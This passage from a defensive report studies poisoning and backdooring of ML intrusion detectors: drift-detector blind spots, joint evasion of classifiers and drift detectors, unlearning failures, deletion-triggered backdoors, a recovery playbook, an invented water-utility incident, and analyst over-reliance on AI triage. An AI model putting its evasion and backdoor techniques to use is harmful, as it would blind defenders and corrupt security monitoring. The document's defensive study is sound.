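The formula also assumes that the detector catches or misses each attack independently. But near-identical attacks tend to succeed or fail together, so the company should measure the normal variation on its own system. It should also break the count down by kind of attack. With 20 kinds and ten examples of each, poison that hid every example of one kind would lower the expected total from 190 to 180.5.

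The company has to keep the seeded records, and the analysts' verdicts on them, out of training. It should list the records in a separate, protected file instead of marking them, because an intruder could copy a visible mark.

A backdoored model still catches about 190 of the 200 seeded attacks because they, like the holdout set, don't contain the attacker's trigger. Varying the timing of the seeded attacks may slightly improve the odds of hitting the trigger, since Spelter and colleagues found that triggers based on total times and long gaps generally needed less poison than triggers based on packet rates. But the tester would still need luck to find the right value, so supervised classifiers also need a feature-by-feature search for backdoors.

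### What a drift alarm can't tell you

Many retraining systems use a drift detector, a program that raises an alarm when incoming data or the model's errors change. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) warn in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that injected data can imitate drift, and that drift detectors at the time could not distinguish it from real drift. False data can make a system adapt when it shouldn't, or slow its adaptation to a real change. The first problem is worse in a common design where the system starts saving recent records when the drift detector issues a warning and, if the warning becomes an alarm, trains a replacement model on those records alone. An attacker who triggers the warning could supply much of the new training set.

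A drift alarm isn't a reliable sign of poisoning either. In *Online AutoML* (2026), researchers flipped labels in traffic from Internet of Things devices and monitored the classifier with EDDM, a drift detector that tracks the distance between errors. Its alarms showed no clear overlap with the flipped labels.

Some changes don't affect the overall statistics. Michel and colleagues distinguish data drift, in which familiar behaviours become more or less common, from concept drift, in which the behaviours themselves change. If contractors use a remote-control tool more often in summer, that is data drift. If attackers adopt the tool while contractors stop using it, the number of sessions may stay the same even though they now come from attackers, and only verified verdicts would reveal the change.

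Drift detectors that compare two periods also have blind spots. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved that for common designs these depend on which periods are compared. For example, if the mix of traffic repeats exactly every day, any two consecutive 24-hour periods look the same. In their tests on artificial data, comparing neighbouring periods missed a repeating pattern that a comparison with all the earlier data found. Blind spots can also be useful. On pressure readings from a water network, comparing one-day periods flagged weekends, while comparing one-week periods mainly flagged a leak. The water company could compare one-week periods to ignore its normal routine, and also compare new readings with a fixed old baseline to catch some of the changes that the weekly comparison misses.

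Real drift can also make detectors less robust to attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) reports that this happens to Android malware detectors as software changes, and that retraining on a growing set of data only partly prevents it. Li, Akil and Bertino's *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) adds that robustness learned on older data may not carry over to newer data.

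### Attacking the drift detector itself

Some drift detectors are learned models, so attackers can try to fool them too. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked a malware classifier and a drift detector together. The classifier sorted new files, and the drift detector picked the 500 least familiar for an analyst to inspect. That was 8% of the 6,212 new Windows files and 12% of the 4,103 new Android apps. To succeed, altered malware had to be classified as benign and stay out of the 500.

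The attacker knew a tenth of the training files, built imitation models from them, and could add features to a file but not remove any. Against the Windows classifier alone, larger alterations raised the attack's success rate from 78–79% to 96–100%. When the classifier was combined with CADE, a drift detector that measures how far a file lies from the centre of each class, making an already large alteration larger could reduce the success rate, because the extreme values made the file stand out. Transcendent, a drift detector that measures the distance from a decision boundary, was much easier to evade when it used the same kind of network as the classifier than when it used an autoencoder. Operators should therefore prefer a drift detector that represents files differently from the classifier it checks.

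In the poisoning tests, the attacker added a trigger to harmless, correctly labelled files. More poison sometimes lowered the combined success rate. The autoencoder has to distinguish the poisoned files to reconstruct them, and when there isn't enough room near the benign centre, it places files with the trigger further out, where they look unfamiliar. In one configuration, increasing the poison from 100 to 1,000 files raised the average distance from the centre from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger autoencoder the distance hardly changed, so operators can't rely on this effect. The Windows results are also weak evidence about poisoning, because the same alterations already fooled an unpoisoned classifier almost every time.

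The drift detector can also let poison into the training data. In the study, as in some real designs, the least familiar files join the next training set, so an attacker can get harmless files selected by making them look unusual. The company could quarantine these files like any other new data and reserve some of its 500 inspections for files chosen at random.

### Recovery in order

If the tests point to poisoning or a compromised interface, the order of the repairs matters.

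1. **Freeze retraining.** The next scheduled run could replace the last good model or spread the damage. The company should also save the current model, its training data and the logs as evidence. *LLM Data Poisoning*, a response playbook written for language models, allows 30 minutes to freeze data collection when somebody finds poisoned records but no effect on live results. If live results are affected, it calls for an immediate return to a known good version.

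2. **Revoke credentials.** Otherwise the attacker can poison the repaired model too. The company needs to replace every key stored on a compromised machine, as well as the one it knows the attacker used.

3. **Fall back on rules or an older model.** The fallback has to pass the seeded test first. Automatic responses should wait for a person's approval from this point on. An older model will miss some newer attacks and raise more false alarms, as Google's year-long comparison of fixed and retrained models showed, so hand-written rules should cover the most urgent gaps.

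4. **Date the first bad record.** If the company keeps 16 weekly models, it can give the missed attack to the middle one and then halve the remaining range each time, which takes four tests. This dates the first bad model, but the first bad record may be days or weeks older, so the analysts also have to check access logs and independent sensors. Tracing a wrong verdict back to particular training records would be more direct, but Li, Li and colleagues, in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, found that even the most advanced standard methods do this unreliably.

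5. **Rebuild from data before that record.** Deleting only the poison that somebody has found may achieve nothing. In an image experiment in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), 500 poisoned images made up 1% of the training set. Retraining without the identified ones brought no improvement until the researchers had identified at least 80% of them. Discarding everything after the first bad record avoids this problem but needs a long archive. To rebuild a 30-day training set from before a poisoning that began 60 days ago, the company needs 90 days of raw logs.

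6. **Re-examine past verdicts.** The analysts run the rebuilt model over everything the damaged one judged and look for missed attacks. They also reverse wrong decisions, such as blocks on legitimate customers. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, which the state's data office wrote for AI incidents in general, includes a similar review and allows ten business days for all the repairs.

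7. **Restore automatic responses last.** A wrong alert costs an analyst a few minutes, but a wrong isolation could disconnect a plant engineer.

Someone needs the authority to take each step at night or on a weekend. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, includes a sample playbook for training-data poisoning and a chart for assigning responsibilities, which could save a small team some work.

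### Can a model forget the poison?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records without retraining the whole model. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) suggests using it when an intrusion detector has learned from a compromised sensor.

Exact unlearning removes the records' influence completely. One method trains a separate model on each part, or shard, of the data, as in partition aggregation. To remove a record's influence, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Magalhães, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets*, tested this with five shards and XGBoost, a common gradient-boosting program. They planted a three-feature backdoor in 0.01% of the training records.

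| | IoT-23 | GeNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 692,080 | 2,244,934 |
| Trigger success, one model trained on everything | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Trigger success after full retraining without the poison | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Trigger success, five shards before unlearning | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Trigger success, five shards after unlearning | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Time for full retraining | 5.3 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
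| Time to retrain the affected shard | 2.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The backdoor was weak in the five-shard model even before unlearning, because the four clean shards outweighed the poisoned one. The researchers had put all the poison into a single shard, whereas an attacker's records would probably be spread across several, each of which would need retraining. For a tree-based detector of this size, unlearning saves only a few seconds, so the water company might as well retrain in full. The researchers also assumed that the poisoned records had already been found, which is the hard part.

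Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead. It appeals most to owners of large neural networks, which are expensive to retrain. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on an image classifier and a small language model. None worked against every kind of poison, even with a complete list of the poisoned records and up to a tenth of the computing effort used for the original training.

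In one case, continued training on clean data raised the poisoned image classifier's accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that full retraining achieved. But it typically failed against poison aimed at particular images, even when overall accuracy looked healthy. Further tests suggest this is because poison moves a model further than the same amount of ordinary data does, and in directions that training on clean data hardly affects. A standard check for whether a model still retains information about a record also missed these failures, so an operator who tries unlearning should test the result with the poison's target or trigger.

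Another method, which weakens the parts of a network most closely tied to the known poison, worked in the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. It failed completely when the poison consisted of swapped labels, and in one dataset it reduced accuracy on other images by about nine percentage points. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. For a detector that judges a million events a day, a loss of 1.41 percentage points would still mean about 14,000 more errors daily. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, likewise finds that how well they remove poison depends on the type of attack and its setting.

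Deleting data can even activate an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds a set of records that together do almost nothing, then asks for some of them to be removed so that the harmful ones take effect. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a version where the attacker strengthens a backdoor by asking for legitimate data to be removed. A company that deletes records at a partner's or supplier's request should therefore test the new model as carefully as it would after adding data.

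### An invented incident at the water company

In a fictional incident, a network detector catches 180 of 200 seeded attacks on the Monday after its weekly retraining. The number of ordinary alerts is normal, and the drift detector has raised no alarm. A breakdown by type of attack shows that the network detector caught only one of ten night-time uploads from the plant's engineering server. It caught 179 of the other 190 attacks, which is about what the analysts expect. Over the previous three weeks, the number of uploads caught had fallen from nine to seven to four.

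The analysts run a four-week-old model on the same records, and it catches nine of the ten uploads, so the records must be reaching the detector. The audit log shows no new exclusions or threshold changes, which points to the training data. They compare the detector's records with those from a separate sensor on the main network cable and find 2,400 night-time uploads that the sensor never saw, about 100 a night for 24 nights. These are only 0.12% of the 2 million training rows, but a small cluster was enough because this detector compares each event with its nearest neighbours. All the forged records came through one forwarder's key.

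Within an hour, the analysts freeze retraining and ask the coordinator of the shared model to leave out the company's last four updates. They revoke the key and replace the other credentials on the forwarder. They restore the four-week-old model and add a hand-written rule that flags any large night-time upload from the plant. The night-time program can still recommend isolating a laptop, but an analyst has to approve it.

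On Tuesday the analysts find in the access log that an unknown address first used the key 26 days earlier, two days before the first forged upload. They treat that first use as the start of the attack. A model trained only on data from before then would be almost identical to the one now in service and just as out of date, so they add later records from the separate sensor, since those records never passed through the forwarder. The new model catches 191 of the 200 seeded attacks, including all ten uploads, and raises no more false alarms than usual on verified benign events.

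On Thursday the analysts run the new model over the sensor's records for the past 26 days. It flags three genuine uploads that the poisoned model had accepted. One is a contractor's backup. The other two went from the engineering server to an address nobody recognises, so the company has a break-in to investigate. The analysts take the server off the network and restore it from a clean copy.

Weekly retraining resumes after two weeks, with new records quarantined first. For another week, the analysts compare the program's recommendations with their own decisions and find no harmful mistakes. They then again let it isolate single office laptops without approval, but keep the two-person rule for larger groups and for every machine in the plant.

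## How failures change the trust people place in security tools

In the invented incident, the water company's analysts went back to letting the night-time program isolate laptops without approval after one good week. That decision reflects their trust, which is what they believe about a tool and what they allow it to do. A good week can raise trust without changing the tool's trustworthiness, which is how reliably it does its job, including when somebody is attacking it.

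Poisoning can lead analysts to ignore a sound detector or rely on a corrupted one. If it makes the detector flag ordinary traffic, analysts learn to dismiss alerts, and they may keep dismissing them after someone repairs the model. A backdoored detector stays accurate on everything except the attacker's traffic, so analysts have good reason to trust its verdict on that traffic too.

If analysts check 1,000 randomly chosen verdicts and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the detector's error rate on such events is below about 0.3%, because a detector that erred more often would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 1,000 right. But if none of those events contained the backdoor's trigger, the check doesn't show how the detector treats events that do.

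### What analysts mean by a false positive

The American retailer Target ignored a correct alarm in 2013. A $1.6 million malware detector that the company had installed a few months earlier flagged malware meant to steal customers' card data. Security staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Target's staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the tool, though this is a guess.

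One study surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers, five of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. Five agreed that their tools often miss attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate. The analysts they interviewed used "false positive" for two things. In a true false alarm, the tool reports a security event that didn't happen. In what one interviewee called a benign trigger, the rule works as intended, but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has decided to accept it. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps for an old program. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most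 of the 99% were benign triggers, so the figure doesn't measure how badly the technology performs.

This may explain why an earlier study, which they cite, found that practitioners did not consider false positives a serious problem. It also affects the remedy, because a better model can reduce false alarms, but benign triggers usually need local knowledge or an exclusion. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Analysts who are used to benign triggers might also mistake a poisoned detector's false alarms for benign triggers and exclude them.

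The study is limited evidence about learned detectors because only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, and the researchers found participants through their own contacts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) study the question using actual records of 115 million alerts that one SOC collected over four years.

### What false alarms do to people's work

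Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect of false alarms. They recruited 52 people at a university, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each participant judged 50 simulated alarms about accounts that had signed in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The researchers did not tell participants the rate or whether their answers were right.

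The two groups caught similar shares of the true alarms, with medians of 83% and 86%. But the group with more false alarms took a median of 18.8 minutes, compared with 13.4 for the other group, and its median precision was 0.33, compared with 0.80.

The rarity of true alarms explains most of the fall in precision. On average, the first group escalated 78% of its true alarms with a precision of 0.80, so it also escalated about a fifth of its false ones. If the second group had escalated its seven true alarms and 43 false ones at the same rates, its precision would have been about 0.39, close to its actual average of 0.42. The false alarms made people slower, but there is little sign that they impaired their judgement. However, the experiment lasted only an hour in a computer lab, so it couldn't reproduce months of fatigue.

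Layman and Roden also summarise older experiments on alarms outside security. When operators knew a system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, they followed its alarms at roughly those rates. When they couldn't check individual alarms, they tended to follow all or none of them. If the water company's analysts behaved like this after poisoning cut precision to 0.9%, they would ignore nearly every alert, including the 95 real ones each day.

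### When analysts follow wrong advice

Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) reports the company's own trial of it, in which 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails. Of the analysts, 52 worked without the agent, 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, and 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue. One was a malicious email marked "not malicious" with a plausible explanation, and the other was a harmless email marked "malicious".

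| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong without the agent | Analysts wrong with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted error) | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 35% | 14% |

The differences for the two "malicious" verdicts could be due to chance, but those for the two "not malicious" verdicts are too large. The agent helped analysts recognise harmless emails but also led them to miss a dangerous one, even though Bono had told them that about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right, which was exactly the rate in their queue. The order of the emails may have added to the effect, because analysts with the agent saw the planted miss among 19 harmless emails, while the others saw all the emails in random order.

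Bono concludes that analysts add little by rechecking "not malicious" verdicts, so the agent should close those emails itself. On the original emails, this arrangement let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That result strongly supports the arrangement if the agent makes only occasional, accidental mistakes. But if an attacker has corrupted the agent, letting it close emails removes the review in which analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses.

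Explanations might help analysts notice such mistakes. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 alerts, four with each style.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
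| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional detail | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

People worked fastest with the written reasons, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The two most accurate styles took more effort, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Nobody sorted alerts without an explanation, so the results can't show how much any style helped compared with no explanation.

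*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that two researchers built during 14 months in a university's SOC. The assistant gathers evidence and drafts a report, but it can't change anything in the SOC's systems, and an analyst makes the final decision. Analysts used it voluntarily for the last four months and reused its output in more than 90% of cases. Adoption rose when the assistant presented its evidence in a form that was easy to check, including screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The reuse rate measures trust rather than accuracy, since analysts can copy a wrong report as easily as a right one. Screenshots can expose an invented finding, but a screenshot of a falsified log would look as convincing as a screenshot of a genuine log.

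Human judgement is hard to audit too. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. A second analyst reading these justifications may therefore learn little about whether the decisions were right.

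Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The interviewees generally rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks from language models. One SOC manager described how people skip a review because the model has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted that they don't always check a model's output. These are accounts of experience and opinion, so they can't show how often a skipped review leads to a missed attack.

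### From accidental errors to deliberate ones

None of these studies gave analysts a poisoned detector. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees raised data poisoning unprompted, but as something they feared. Bono's planted verdicts come closest, because someone chose which emails the agent would get wrong, but the aim was to measure analysts' behaviour, and each analyst saw only two planted errors.

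Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that most research on attacks against AI assumes the system acts alone and leaves out the people who interpret its advice. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023) is an exception. It examines attacks meant to make people stop relying on AI advice, though not for security tools.

Extending these findings from accidental to deliberate errors is therefore an inference. It is fairly safe while the corruption remains hidden, because an analyst who sees a wrong verdict with a plausible explanation can't tell whether an attacker or an ordinary error produced it. It is much less safe once people learn of the attack, because they might blame the attacker and forgive the tool, or distrust every verdict it has ever given. None of these studies shows which is more likely.

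### What customers did after the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software caused a global computer outage. Although it wasn't an attack, customers had to decide whether to keep giving the company the same control over their machines.

ETR's *CrowdStrike-related outage impact widespread and significant* (2024) reports a survey of 100 customers on the day of the CrowdStrike outage. Of these, 55% said they would reconsider making CrowdStrike their main supplier or think about relying on it less. But 71% said it would be difficult to replace, and 56% said they were unlikely to replace it.

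Few customers left CrowdStrike in the months after the outage. Its gross retention, the share of existing customers' recurring payments that it keeps before counting any extra purchases, was over 97% in the first full quarter afterward. That was a fall of less than half a percentage point, according to CIO Dive. S&P Global quotes the head of SentinelOne, a competitor, as saying that some customers did switch.

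Customers who stayed with CrowdStrike became more cautious about spending. Axios' *CrowdStrike customers delay, scrutinize deals after global IT outage* (2024) reports that some deals needed approval from chief executives or boards. CrowdStrike's net retention, which counts extra purchases, fell from 119% in January 2024 to 112% a year later, according to Latka, a business-data site. This means that a group of customers was together paying 12% more than a year earlier, down from 19% more in January 2024.

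Although CrowdStrike's retention was high, 74% of its customers reported some loss of trust in the brand, according to *Code Red* (2024), a survey by the market research firm Vanson Bourne. People can keep using a tool they trust less when it is hard to replace or they are under contract. A high renewal rate after a failure is therefore weak evidence that customers believe in the product, and no evidence that the product is reliable.

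The clearest changes concerned updates. CrowdStrike (2024) promised to send each update to a small group of machines first, monitor them, and then release it in stages. It also promised customers more control over when and where updates are deployed. A survey by the software company Adaptavist, reported by TechCentral.ie, found that a third of organisations had already changed their own update procedures. It is less clear whether customers reduced the permissions that security software has on their machines. Doing so would have limited the damage from a malicious update as well as a faulty one.

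The outage was obvious, whereas poisoning may go unnoticed for months, so the case is a better guide to how organisations respond to a known failure than to whether they would detect a hidden one. Staged updates would help with both kinds of failure only if monitoring also checks whether the model still detects attacks, because a poisoned model can run normally on the first group of machines while missing the attack it was poisoned to hide.

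### Why a high benchmark score is weak evidence

Buyers often have to decide whether to trust a detector before they have used it, and a supplier may offer a near-perfect score on a public dataset as evidence. In *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026) call the impression such scores create an "illusion of model efficacy". They tested several classifiers on attacks missing from the training data and concluded that good results lose much of their value when a detector faces unfamiliar attacks. They attribute part of the problem to how researchers evaluate detectors and propose seven criteria for better tests.

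*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* measures how much a detector's score depends on how the data is split for training and testing. One attack campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical connections, so after a random split the detector only has to recognise connections like those it trained on. On CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 score for telling attacks from benign traffic was 0.997 with a random split. When the study held out whole campaigns or days of attacks for testing, the best score was 0.596, and that detector missed more than half of the attack connections.

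The stricter test is deliberately hard, because some of the attacks left out of training used tools that the training data didn't include. Errors in the dataset also account for much of the drop. On a corrected version, the best score under the stricter test was 0.949. So the problem is partly bad data and partly bad testing, and a buyer who sees only the headline score can't tell the two apart.

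A detector that does well on one network may do badly on another. After training on the 2017 dataset, a gradient-boosting model caught only 23.5% of the attacks in a similar dataset from 2018, although 99.6% of its alerts were correct. An analyst who judged it only by its alerts would trust it and not see that it missed most attacks. The study also found classifiers that detected cross-site scripting, an attack that injects code into a web page, from connection records that don't contain the page's text. They had probably learned an incidental pattern in how the researchers generated the attacks.

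Industrial detectors have shown similar weaknesses. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) trained three detectors without examples of particular attacks and found that the detectors were largely unable to recognise those attacks later. They behaved more like collections of signatures than models of normal operation.

These findings also affect poisoning research, much of which uses the same datasets. For example, the shared detector withstood label flipping on CICIDS2017, but this may only mean that it still recognises familiar campaigns.

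### Letting trust follow reliability

Publishing error rates is a good starting point, since people in the older alarm experiments adjusted their behaviour to rates they knew. The rates should cover each kind of attack on the buyer's own network. They should also separate false alarms from benign triggers, as Alahmadi and colleagues recommend, so that nobody blames the model for alarms caused by a company's old software. Publishing rates isn't enough, because the analysts in Bono's trial knew the agent's error rate and still followed its wrong advice.

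Analysts also need to see whether the detector is receiving its data. An alert page could show which sources have stopped sending data, when the model last retrained, and how many planted test attacks it caught that week. The argument for such a display comes from incidents such as Microsoft's missing logs in 2024, and nobody seems to have tested whether it changes analysts' decisions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies examine how trust signals of any kind affect which alerts analysts escalate. A status light that is always green could encourage over-reliance, so the display should give the time and result of the last test.

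Explanations work best when analysts can compare them with something outside the model. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a system that helps analysts investigate alerts, shows evidence for and against each type of event without recommending an answer. The paper warns that delaying the AI's recommendation until the analyst has thought about the alert can make people, particularly experienced analysts, rely too little on good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) varies the explanation with the user's trust, giving counterarguments when trust is high and supporting arguments when it is low. Such adjustments reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% in tests with laypeople and doctors, but they haven't had a comparable test with security analysts.

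The water company can expand automation in stages as evidence accumulates. If all 30 recommendations its program made in the trial week were correct, the analysts could rule out an error rate above about 10% with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1%, they would need about 300 correct recommendations in a row. The company could reach that number sooner by including simulated incidents, and it could restart the count after each change of model. It should also withdraw permissions when the program fails a seeded test.

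After a failure, suppliers need to disclose what went wrong and what they are changing. Forrester's *CrowdStrike Holds Its Fal.Con Conference As It Tries To Move On* (2024) reports that customers at the conference that autumn had heard enough apologies and wanted to know about the changes. CrowdStrike's high customer retention is consistent with openness helping, but customers also found the company hard to replace, and the two effects can't be separated. Disclosure is of more practical use after poisoning, because customers can't remove bad records or re-examine old verdicts until they know which dates and models are affected.

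### The cost of more human review

People make mistakes too, so having them check every alert may not be the safest response to an unreliable tool. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates what happens in a simulated SOC when analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they review. As their capacity rises from 12% of alerts to all of them, the probability that a false alarm leads to action falls from 0.126 to 0.007. The probability of detecting a real attack also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885, because analysts wrongly dismiss some real alerts. This drop in detection follows from the assumed 90%, not from measurements of real analysts, who might do worse when tired.

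Review also takes time. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is riskier than wrongly locking an account, which an administrator can unlock the next day. That reasoning works for an office account but not for a control system in a treatment plant. The water company's two analysts can review only 192 alerts a day, so each extra check on a harmless-looking alert leaves less time for the others.

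They could use a small part of that time to check alerts the AI has closed. Suppose it closes 900 alerts a day, including five real attacks that it misses because of poisoning. If the analysts review 20 closed alerts a day, chosen at random, and recognise 83% of the attacks they see, they have about a 73% chance of finding at least one within two weeks. The 83% comes from Bono's analysts who worked without the agent. Those who saw its verdicts caught only 54%, so the water company should hide the AI's verdict and explanation until the analyst has decided.
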